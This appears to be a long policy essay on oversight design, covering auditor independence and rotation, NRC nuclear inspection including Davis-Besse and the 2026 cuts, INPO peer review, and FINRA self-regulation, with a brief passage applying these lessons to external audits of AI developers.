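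| Re-inspection of a sample | Part of the Gujarat package; New York's checks on garages did not end leniency | A second team must repeat part of the work |

Under random assignment, a company can't shop for a lenient verifier, and pooled fees mean it can't withhold payment after a bad report. A weaker version makes the company pay in advance. New York's attorney general obtained such an agreement from the rating agencies in 2008. Advance payment protects the verifier's fee for the current job, but the company can still hire a different verifier for the next one.

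A fixed term gives similar protection while it lasts, but if the client can renew it, the verifier has a reason to please the client as the term nears its end. California's greenhouse gas rules address this by requiring companies to change their verification firm every six years.

Rotation can mean replacing the individual auditor or the whole firm. Replacing individuals is cheaper because the firm keeps its files and much of its knowledge of the client. Some managers of factory-auditing firms told Short and colleagues that returning auditors worked faster, which lowered the cost. Returning auditors also reported fewer violations, perhaps because they had become friendly with the factory's managers or kept looking at the same things.

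Replacing the audit firm loses more knowledge, especially in a complicated business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for more than a year at a time, since learning a client's books is expensive. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Gujarat limit suggests that rotation achieves little if the company still chooses each new auditor.

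The ban on consulting that followed Enron removed one source of pressure on auditors, but under such a ban Wirecard would still have chosen and paid EY as its auditor. Re-inspection directly tests the quality of a checker's work, whoever paid for that work, and a regulator can limit the expense by re-inspecting only a sample. For re-inspection to work, bad work must carry a real penalty, and a second team must be able to reproduce the first team's result.

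Researchers have begun to apply these lessons to AI. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) criticizes proposals that rely on audits controlled by the company under review, and treats the selection, payment and rotation of auditors as basic design choices. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a pool of auditors, appointed to each job by expertise and funded by public money and industry fees. While few firms can test advanced models, appointing auditors by expertise is more practical than choosing them by lottery. But whoever makes the appointments would need to know the field well and have no stake in the developers.

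## What do government inspectors do at a nuclear plant?

An American nuclear operator can't choose its inspectors or withhold their pay. The NRC assigns them, and compulsory fees on the companies it regulates fund most of its budget (about $546 million of $626 million in fiscal 2004, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004)). Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, an inspector has no contract to lose by reporting a fault. But independent inspectors can still fail to recognize a serious problem.

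### Resident inspectors

Government inspectors used to visit plants occasionally from regional offices. In 1974 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, tried stationing "resident inspectors" at two plant sites because it was disappointed with operators' quality programmes. The NRC expanded the trial in 1977. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted, it decided to place two resident inspectors at every plant. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) covers this history. Recent proposals to put government evaluators inside AI companies resemble this arrangement.

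Resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch the control room, observe tests and repairs, and respond when something goes wrong. They also read the operator's reports of faults. A plant can produce several thousand a year, so inspectors concentrate on the equipment that matters most for safety. They know their plant well but can't be experts in everything, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends specialist teams from its regional offices to examine engineering, radiation protection, emergency planning and security.

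### How a fault becomes a grade

Since April 2000, the NRC has combined this work in its Reactor Oversight Process. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) acknowledges that the previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent and subjective. The new one uses both inspectors' findings and performance indicators that operators report themselves, such as the number of emergency shutdowns and the rate at which cooling water leaks.

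When inspectors find a fault, they first decide whether it is "more than minor". The operator must correct a minor fault, but it normally stays out of the published inspection report. The NRC rates more serious faults by colour. For most faults that affect the reactor, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of less than 1 in a million, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and red anything higher.

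Suppose a resident inspector discovers that workers fitted the wrong part to a backup cooling pump, and that the pump would have failed in an emergency. Without the pump, the annual chance of core damage rises by 2 in 100,000. The pump had the wrong part for three months, so the NRC counts a quarter of that increase, or 5 in a million, and proposes a white grade. If the fault had lasted a full year, the grade would have been yellow. The operator can challenge the estimate before the NRC makes it final.

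The NRC then enters the grade in a table called the Action Matrix, which determines its response:

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green grades | Normal inspections |
| 2 | White grades | Checks that the operator has found and fixed the cause |
| 3 | A yellow grade | Sends a larger team to look for wider weaknesses |
| 4 | A red grade, several yellows, or a serious problem that persists | Examines the whole plant and may issue orders |
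| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Keeps the reactor shut until it is satisfied |

The faulty pump puts its reactor in column 2, where it stays until the operator passes a follow-up inspection.

Grades can also build on one another. In 2004, engineers at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona found air in emergency cooling pipes that should have been full of water. The NRC graded the fault yellow in 2005, and its follow-up inspectors were not satisfied with the operator's response. In 2006, a backup generator at one reactor failed. The NRC graded that fault white, moved the reactor to column 4 and examined the plant in depth. It returned Palo Verde to normal oversight in 2009, after the operator improved. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a frequent critic of the NRC, praised the agency for strengthening its warnings until the owner reversed the decline.

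The NRC loosened the table's rules in early 2026. Several white grades no longer move a reactor into column 3, and a white fault that the operator finds itself no longer counts towards the reactor's column, though inspectors still check the repair. Operators now have more reason to look for their own faults, but the NRC will respond less strongly to a run of moderate problems.

### Davis-Besse

The Union of Concerned Scientists cited Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, as an example of the process at its worst. Its cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode steel. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid of the steel vessel that holds the reactor core.

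In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up in another plant's nozzles, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002.

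During the shutdown, workers found cracked nozzles and began to repair them. On March 5 one nozzle tipped sideways, though more than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC later made a preliminary estimate that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. If the lining had burst, backup systems would have had to keep the core from melting. The NRC argued that even if those systems had failed, the containment building would probably have kept the radiation in.

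Signs of the leak had been visible for years. FirstEnergy's staff cleaned boric acid from the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. In 2000 the staff photographed rust-coloured acid on the lid. FirstEnergy came to treat the cleaning as routine maintenance. For more than a decade it had also put off, mainly because of cost, a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

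The NRC's resident inspectors knew about the acid, the rust and the leakage, but not how serious they could be. Cooling water was leaking from unidentified sources at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, several times the earlier rate but well below the limit of 1 gallon a minute. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one resident inspector the photographs. The inspector told GAO that he didn't remember them and would not have thought them important. The regional inspector who oversaw work on the lid in 2000 did not know about the NRC's own warnings on boric acid. Others at the agency knew of tests showing that acid from a small leak could remove about 4 inches of steel a year.

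The regional office was short of staff and busy with plants it considered worse. After the new oversight process began in 2000, inspectors also left the leakage out of their reports because it was below the NRC's limits. Every grade Davis-Besse received before the discovery was green.

INPO, the plant operators' organization, had also been evaluating Davis-Besse, but it keeps its evaluations confidential, so outsiders can't compare what its evaluators saw with what they concluded. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO and NRC assessments of 56 facilities, including Davis-Besse, and reported many disparities, according to a reply from the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin. That was years before the corrosion, so readers can infer little from it about what INPO knew in 2002.

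The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the operator, the regulator and the industry could have prevented the damage. All three had failed to learn from earlier leaks and corrosion. FirstEnergy had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not put together the information it already had.

GAO also criticized the decision to let the plant keep running. The NRC's risk estimate was too low, yet still exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. The NRC's inspector general said the agency had considered the cost of a shutdown to FirstEnergy. The commissioners called the report's most serious criticisms unfair and pointed out that the staff had known about possible cracks but not about the hole. That is a good defence against the charge that they knowingly took a risk with a corroded lid, but it doesn't address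 GAO's criticism of the risk estimate.

GAO recommended that the NRC look for early signs of declining safety in the way a company runs its plant. The NRC refused, saying this would draw it into managing plants. Yet it had already made FirstEnergy's safety culture a condition of reopening Davis-Besse in March 2004, and it required independent assessments of that culture every year for five years. By the time the plant reopened, the shutdown had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005. In 2006, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million in a settlement with prosecutors and accepted that they could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about whether the plant was safe to keep running.

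### Correct and complete declarations

NRC rules require operators to give information that is both accurate and complete. International nuclear inspectors make the same distinction. A declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing that the country had to declare. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and it largely matched the records. After the Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting. Inspectors can test correctness by checking each declared item, but to test completeness they have to search for things that weren't declared. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access and more information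 in countries that accept it.

### The 2026 cuts

On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved the largest change to the oversight process since it began. The staff had proposed to cut the normal inspection programme by 38 percent. Their estimates are for a typical site with two reactors:

| Area | Hours a year before | Proposed hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
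| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Operators' handling of problems, performance indicators and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Two resident inspectors will stay at each plant. The biggest change is to engineering inspections, which look for hidden design faults and have averaged 280 hours a year. NRC staff wanted to replace them with a 175-hour inspection every year. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners instead ordered one every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year.

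The commissioners were more cautious about the team that checks how well an operator finds and fixes its own problems. The staff had wanted to end the team's regular visits because, in ten years, it had found none of the 12 white faults discovered under that inspection procedure. The commissioners kept the visits but scheduled them every three years, with two inspectors instead of four. Obadina and Siwy put the reduced visits at 35 hours a year in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. The NRC still describes the overall cut as 38 percent, but with these two changes the staff's figures imply about 42 percent.

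The NRC bases its case on 25 years of performance data. Events that could have led towards core damage have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their rate in the process's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. White, yellow and red findings have been about 70 percent less common since 2015 than before, although the staff say that changes to the security grades explain part of that drop.

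Plants have very probably become safer. But that happened while inspectors spent about 2,000 hours a year at each site, so the data can't show how plants will perform with 1,200. The staff admit they cannot calculate how many hours are enough. They also warn that without large teams, inspectors may miss hidden faults and take longer to notice early signs of decline.

The NRC is also raising the threshold for recording a fault. In most areas, a fault will count as more than minor only if it had an actual effect, such as disabling a safety system. A fault that might make the plant less reliable in future will usually count as minor. The staff expect this to make inspectors more consistent. But Davis-Besse's inspectors had also left a slow leak out of their reports because it was within limits. The official who signed for the region that includes Davis-Besse did not agree to the staff's paper,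 and the NRC has not published an internal objection to the new threshold. The staff also plan to spend fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion. An exact repeat of Davis-Besse is unlikely because the NRC has required more thorough examinations of reactor lids since 2002, but the next serious fault may occur elsewhere.

Before the vote, CNN's Nilsen reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that the cuts could lead to more self-policing. Former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane compared the situation with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when the operator's own inspections had overlooked safety problems. An NRC employee told Nilsen, "We have found stuff the plants did not find," but did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency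 planning produced few findings because operators now ran these programmes well.

The clearest increase in self-policing will be in security drills, in which mock attackers try to reach vital equipment. Federal law requires these drills at least every three years, and the NRC has run them since 1991. It will phase out its own drills by 2028 and observe drills run by each operator instead, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Until then, operators may help write the scenario, but the NRC will still choose the targets and the routes of attack. NRC staff also proposed to stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective", which they thought encouraged a win-or-lose mentality. The earlier drills exposed weaknesses. Attackers reached their targets in 9 of 59 exercises between April 2000 and August 2001, according to an NRC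 commissioner who was defending the industry's security.

The NRC plans to review the new programme by December 2028, and the commissioners say inspections could increase again if safety declines significantly. They also decided that future changes to the oversight process will not normally need their vote. The staff will only have to notify them, sometimes in notes that the public never sees, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

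## How did nuclear operators come to inspect one another?

Nuclear plant operators inspect one another through INPO, which they set up in 1979 after an accident at one company's plant had put all of them at risk. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the cuts to the NRC's own inspections by pointing to the industry's safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

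### Three Mile Island and the shared risk

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission blamed "people-related problems" more than faulty equipment, according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. The plant's owner had trained its control room operators as the NRC required, but the commission found those requirements "shallow", as Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported.

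The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended stricter regulation, but it also called for the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", arrange independent evaluations and share what each plant learned from its mistakes. It suggested that the "recently created" INPO, which the operators had set up before the commission reported, might do this.

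The best-known history of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Its title echoes what Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (quoted in Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, 2012). A country can get its electricity from other sources, so an accident at the worst plant might lead the government to close the best ones too. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to phase out nuclear power.

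Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking. A reckless bank can also damage its rivals, but governments think the economy can't do without banks, so banks expect the industry as a whole to survive. Nuclear operators also had little to gain from taking risks, because regulators set their revenues. Most of them sold power in separate regions, which made it easier for them to share information.

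### Inside an evaluation

Chief executives of the member companies sit on INPO's board. INPO's founders considered a board of outsiders, but others argued that the industry would not accept one. INPO has an advisory council of outsiders instead. Members' dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025). It has about 305 permanent employees and 70 on loan from the industry, usually for 18 to 24 months. It also expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

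For most of INPO's history, a team of 15 to 20 people evaluated each plant about every two years. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams made up of INPO staff, senior reactor operators and specialists from other companies, employees of the plant being evaluated, and an industry executive as adviser. A team spent two weeks on site, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

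The evaluators watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies. If the timing allows, they also observe refuelling, startups and major repairs. They examine maintenance, engineering, chemistry, radiation protection and training, and they judge how well managers lead the plant, an area the NRC has been reluctant to enter. They measure all this against INPO's objectives, and their report lists strengths and areas for improvement. The plant commits to specific remedies, and the next team checks whether they worked. At a closing meeting, the team leaders may also tell the chief executive about concerns they can't yet support with firm evidence.

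INPO began grading plants in 1983. The grades run from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose safety margin is "substantially reduced". In 2007, INPO said it had not given a 5 for more than a decade. Unlike most of the NRC's colour grades, which depend on a risk calculation, an INPO grade depends on the overall judgement of experienced people.

In 2021, INPO began alternating full reviews, carried out by 18 to 25 people under the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with smaller visits of its own. The basic team for an INPO visit has four people, and INPO adds more if the plant's record is worrying. Between visits, INPO staff monitor each plant's data. INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that just under 70 percent of plants were in the category that gets the least attention, and that INPO wanted 90 percent there by 2030.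 Well-run plants are therefore likely to get less attention from both INPO and the NRC.

### Grades in front of rivals

The chief executives meet privately once a year to see how their plants compare. One of them told Rees that Zack Pate, then INPO's president, showed the best plants first and praised their owners, who also received a plaque. Pate then worked down the list to the plants rated four and five and discussed their problems frankly. The executive called this "management by embarrassment" and said that "we all want to be a one".

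Claims Journal reported in 2010 that attendance was compulsory and that the heads of weak plants had to explain their plans to the others. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal units.

A poor grade can also cost a company money. INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the operators own collectively, and says the results affect members' insurance rates. INPO can suspend a company that ignores it. As of 2007 it had never done so, but it said suspension would limit the company's ability to get insurance.

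### Training and the agreement with the NRC

Since 1993, an NRC rule has required plants to train their staff systematically, and a plant can comply by having its training programmes accredited by the National Nuclear Accrediting Board. INPO examines the programmes and supports the board, but the board makes the decisions. Five members sit on each case, and at least three must come from outside the utilities. The board can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation, which otherwise lasts six years. The NRC nominates some of the board's members, observes its sessions and checks every year that the process still satisfies the rule.

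A written agreement covers the rest of INPO's relationship with the NRC. INPO gives the NRC general documents and operating data, some of which the NRC uses in its own oversight. NRC staff may watch an evaluation if the operator agrees. If an INPO team finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the company first, and makes sure the NRC hears about it if the company doesn't report it. In March 2026, the NRC commissioners told their staff to consider updating the agreement, but only after the review of the inspection cuts due in December 2028.

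### Peach Bottom

Embarrassment works on executives who care what their peers think. Executives at the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted such pressure for years, as Pate described in a January 1988 letter to a company board member.

INPO found declining standards at the plant in December 1984 and told the chief executive. Its evaluators returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote that standards were "unacceptably low", and when the company responded defensively, he went to Philadelphia to see its top two executives privately. The NRC had similar complaints, and its chairman also met the chief executive. In October 1986, INPO saw some improvement and improved the plant's grade from 5 to 4.

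On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after General Electric engineers reported that operators were sleeping on shift. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to make the control room crews more professional, and they had complained to its managers without success before going to the NRC.

The chief executive then asked INPO for a panel of five industry advisers. But the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel, and its senior managers kept treating the trouble as local to the plant. INPO gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5 in September. At a meeting in October, the chief executive asked in effect why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December, after some resistance, the company let an INPO manager read its internal investigation. In it, witnesses described operators playing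 video games, having rubber-band fights and, on one occasion, all being asleep in the control room.

In the January letter, Pate bypassed the executives and told the board that the company had removed operators and plant managers but had apparently held nobody at headquarters responsible. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The board pushed the top managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms, according to Taylor and Wolak, who draw on Rees.

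Taylor and Wolak say people in the industry often cite this as the first proof that INPO could hold a member to account. They credit the advisory panel and leave out the NRC's shutdown. But Peach Bottom kept running for 15 months after its first rating of 5. When Pate wrote to the board, the plant had been shut for nine months and couldn't restart without the NRC's approval. Peer pressure reached the company's leaders only when a government order backed it.

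### Who may read the reports

Pate marked the letter "private and confidential", and outsiders rarely see such documents. This one became public because Philadelphia Electric gave the NRC a copy, which the NRC released after a freedom of information request.

INPO once sent its evaluation reports to every member. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that the evaluators had been "pulling their punches", because chief executives were nervous about the risks of blunt written criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, said in 2010 that this had made discussions more candid. INPO has an interest in saying so, but Rees had read the bland earlier reports himself. INPO also argues that plant employees speak frankly only if they trust it to keep their comments private.

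The shared risk gives operators another reason for secrecy, since a damning report on one plant could turn the public against all of them. People who live near a plant can't learn its grade. Critics of nuclear power tried to change this in court. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Public Citizen, asked the NRC to release safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given it, and the NRC refused.

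The case lasted more than eight years. Under an earlier ruling, the government could withhold business information if releasing it would make such information harder to obtain or would harm the company's competitive position. Critical Mass argued that the NRC and INPO had not shown enough evidence of harm, and appeals judges twice sided with it. In August 1992, the full appeals court ruled against it by seven votes to four. The court held that information a company gives voluntarily is confidential if the company would not normally publish it, as the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 1993. In 2019, in a case about food-stamp sales, it also removed the requirement to prove competitive harm for information that companies must provide.

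The NRC could have compelled operators to submit such information. It accepted voluntary submissions instead, which caused less conflict but meant the public could not see the reports.

Even INPO's general statements can be hard to interpret. In January 2025, INPO wrote that the industry was finding it "challenging" to halve the number of serious equipment and operating events from the 2021 level. A year later, Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten every annual target for reducing such events. Both statements may be true if the early targets were modest, but an outsider can't check this.

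### Did INPO make the plants safer?

The plants' record has improved greatly since 1979. In the early 1980s, a typical American plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, according to INPO. INPO told the Senate in the late 1990s that significant safety events had fallen from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to about 0.1 in 1997.

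Output is a weak measure of safety, since a plant can run steadily with a serious hidden fault, as Davis-Besse did. But shutdowns and significant events fell too, so the improvement in safety was almost certainly real. It is much harder to say how much INPO contributed, because every American operator has belonged to it since 1979 and researchers can't compare members with non-members.

Camacho cites 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The model shows how shared lessons could produce such gains, but it can't show that they did, because its results depend on what the modellers assumed about learning.

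The NRC's own reforms are the most serious rival explanation. After Three Mile Island, the agency demanded better control rooms and more training, and it inspected plants more closely. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) describe how it kept several plants shut for years in the late 1980s. They found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after the accident than before, and fell most at the plants that had been worst. INPO and the NRC both focused on weak plants, so this result fits either explanation equally well, and plants with very bad records tend to improve somewhat anyway.

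Some troubled plants closed for good, including Maine Yankee and Zion in the late 1990s, and these closures alone would have raised average output. But the average kept rising between 1998 and 2010, when no plants closed. Operators also had new financial reasons to keep their reactors running. In 1988, for example, California fixed a price for power from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running costs, so the owner earned more for every extra hour of operation. Many plants also passed to larger, more experienced companies, and the number of operating companies fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 in 2012.

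About half of all US reactors changed owners after states opened their electricity markets to competition. Taylor and Wolak feared that the new owners might take more risks. A reactor that costs $15 per megawatt-hour to run can sell its power for as much as $3,000 per megawatt-hour during a shortage, which makes it expensive to stop for a safety check. The evidence so far suggests the opposite. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. Her measures included fires and serious enforcement actions, which are so rare that she calls the estimates noisy. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this research, and found much smaller and less certain effects.

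Changes of ownership can't explain most of the progress, because significant events had fallen by more than 90 percent before 2001, and half of the sales took place in that year or later. INPO and the NRC are the most likely causes of the early gains, but they worked on the same plants in the same years. INPO probably deserves a good share of the credit, especially for management and for spreading lessons between companies, which the NRC's rules covered poorly. Nobody has a sound estimate of how large that share is.

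### Copies abroad and at sea

After Chernobyl in 1986, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). INPO runs its Atlanta centre, which covers plants in countries including Canada, Romania and South Africa. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a WANO member, so peer review doesn't guarantee that a company will prepare for the most severe accidents.

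The offshore oil industry considered the model after BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. Ellis and Pate both testified to the presidential commission on the spill. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal that any new body would supplement strong federal regulation. Morris argued that such a body would have led drillers to share lessons about well pressure long before the accident.

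In January 2011, the commission recommended a safety institute independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. Later that year, the Petroleum Institute set up its own Center for Offshore Safety. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby for or publicize nuclear power because it thinks doing so would damage its credibility. Oil companies also compete more directly than the nuclear utilities of 1979 did, and they guard their drilling methods. They did share some of the risk, since the government halted deepwater drilling for several months after the spill. But few could have feared that one company's accident would end offshore drilling for good.

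### Reactor startups

INPO's universal membership is now in doubt. Dozens of companies want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States, and most have never built one. Camacho reported in April 2026 that of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for such reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join, and the other four did not reply or did not say whether they would.

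The newcomers have some good reasons to wait. INPO designed its methods around large conventional plants, and many of the newcomers' reactors are small and have not been built. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Developers also want to protect their designs, so INPO has signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies across the industry and begun talks with another five. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, expects newcomers to question any cost that doesn't directly help them make money.

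An accident at a startup's reactor could still turn the public against every plant in the country. A startup with one small reactor has far less to lose from such a backlash than a utility with a dozen large ones, so the argument that persuaded every operator in 1979 may not persuade startups. Companies that use the NRC's two established licensing routes will have to satisfy its training rule, which gives them a reason to deal with INPO. Insurers may give them another reason, because they consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

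## Can an industry body discipline its own members?

American firms that trade securities for the public must join FINRA, whereas a reactor startup can decline to join INPO. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body with legal power to make and enforce rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. It can end a broker's career, a stronger sanction than the embarrassment INPO can cause a chief executive. FINRA oversaw 639,723 registered brokers in 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

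### How a private body came to hold legal power

In the 1930s, thousands of American dealers traded securities directly with customers and one another instead of through a stock exchange, and the SEC had too few staff to police them. The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers form associations that would write rules and discipline members under the SEC's supervision. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's part in self-regulation to a shotgun kept "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use".

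Dealers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939. Membership was voluntary, but NASD members could not give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so staying out was expensive. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for almost every firm that deals with the public. NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 and took the name FINRA.

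The SEC can overrule both FINRA's rules and its punishments. Most rule changes need the SEC's approval, though those that FINRA considers uncontroversial can take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC can also rewrite existing rules. A member that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

FINRA's fees rise with trading volume and the industry's revenue, so it earns more when its members do. FINRA (2026) reports that it gave them $150 million in rebates in 2025. But a member can't withhold its fees over an unwelcome finding, because FINRA could cancel its membership. Some brokers worry instead that FINRA might fine them to raise money. FINRA (2026) states in its budget summary for 2026 that it sets no targets for fines and could meet its budget goals without collecting any.

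### From examination to expulsion

If a broker has been moving retired customers into funds that pay her a high commission, FINRA might find out from a customer or from its examiners, who visit every firm at least once every four years and risky ones more often. In 2024, investors sent FINRA 11,908 complaints, and its staff reviewed 75,125 advertisements and other sales messages. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, writes in a preface to Eckert and Paredes's *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (2026) that most enforcement cases start with referrals from examiners and other monitoring staff.

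Investigators can then demand documents and testimony from the broker and her firm, and FINRA can bar her from the industry if she refuses. It cannot compel outsiders, such as her bank, to cooperate. For a small lapse, she may receive only a cautionary letter. If the staff plan to bring formal charges, they normally tell her first and give her 30 days to argue against the charges in writing. Many brokers settle at this point.

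If a broker contests FINRA's charges, a hearing officer employed by FINRA hears the case, usually with two panel members from the industry. The broker can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and most penalties don't take effect until that appeal is over (Federal Register, 2025). FINRA's board may also choose to review the case. The broker can then appeal to the SEC, which refuses to hear people who skipped the internal appeal.

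FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives these results:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Repayments to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |
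| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

FINRA does bar people, but not many. In 2024 it barred 182, about one for every 3,500 registered brokers. It expels very few of its more than 3,000 member firms.

For 2025, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions, 22 percent fewer than the 552 it counted for 2024. Its method differs from FINRA's, so its totals can't be added to the table. Another ThinkAdvisor (2026) article reports that, by the firm's count, fines, repayments and surrendered profits rose from $87 million to $154 million. Fines accounted for only $16 million of the increase. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) links the drop in cases to the Trump administration's retreat from regulation, but also notes that the number has been falling for a decade.

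Small firms complain that FINRA is harder on them than on large ones. Lawyers cited in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* calculate that formal actions against small firms have risen by more than 90 percent since 2020, while those against large firms have fallen by about 32 percent. The counts alone don't show whether FINRA prefers opponents who can't afford a long legal dispute or whether small firms have been breaking more rules.

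### How Nasdaq's dealers kept prices apart

NASD's worst failure involved Nasdaq, the electronic stock market that it owned. Nasdaq dealers made money from the spread, the difference between the price they paid for a share and the higher price they sold it for. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as $20⅛. This kept the spread at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents.

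Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Dealers in several of the largest shares, including Microsoft and Intel, started using odd eighths almost immediately, and spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. Competition alone is unlikely to have produced such a sudden change.

In August 1996, the SEC reported that dealers had followed a shared pricing convention and harassed colleagues who offered customers better prices. NASD had received information about the practice but had not investigated it properly. The SEC also found that dealers had too much influence over NASD's enforcement, which had concentrated on small trading firms costing the dealers money. NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement, and to fill at least half its board with people from outside the industry. It had already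 moved regulation into a separate subsidiary. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

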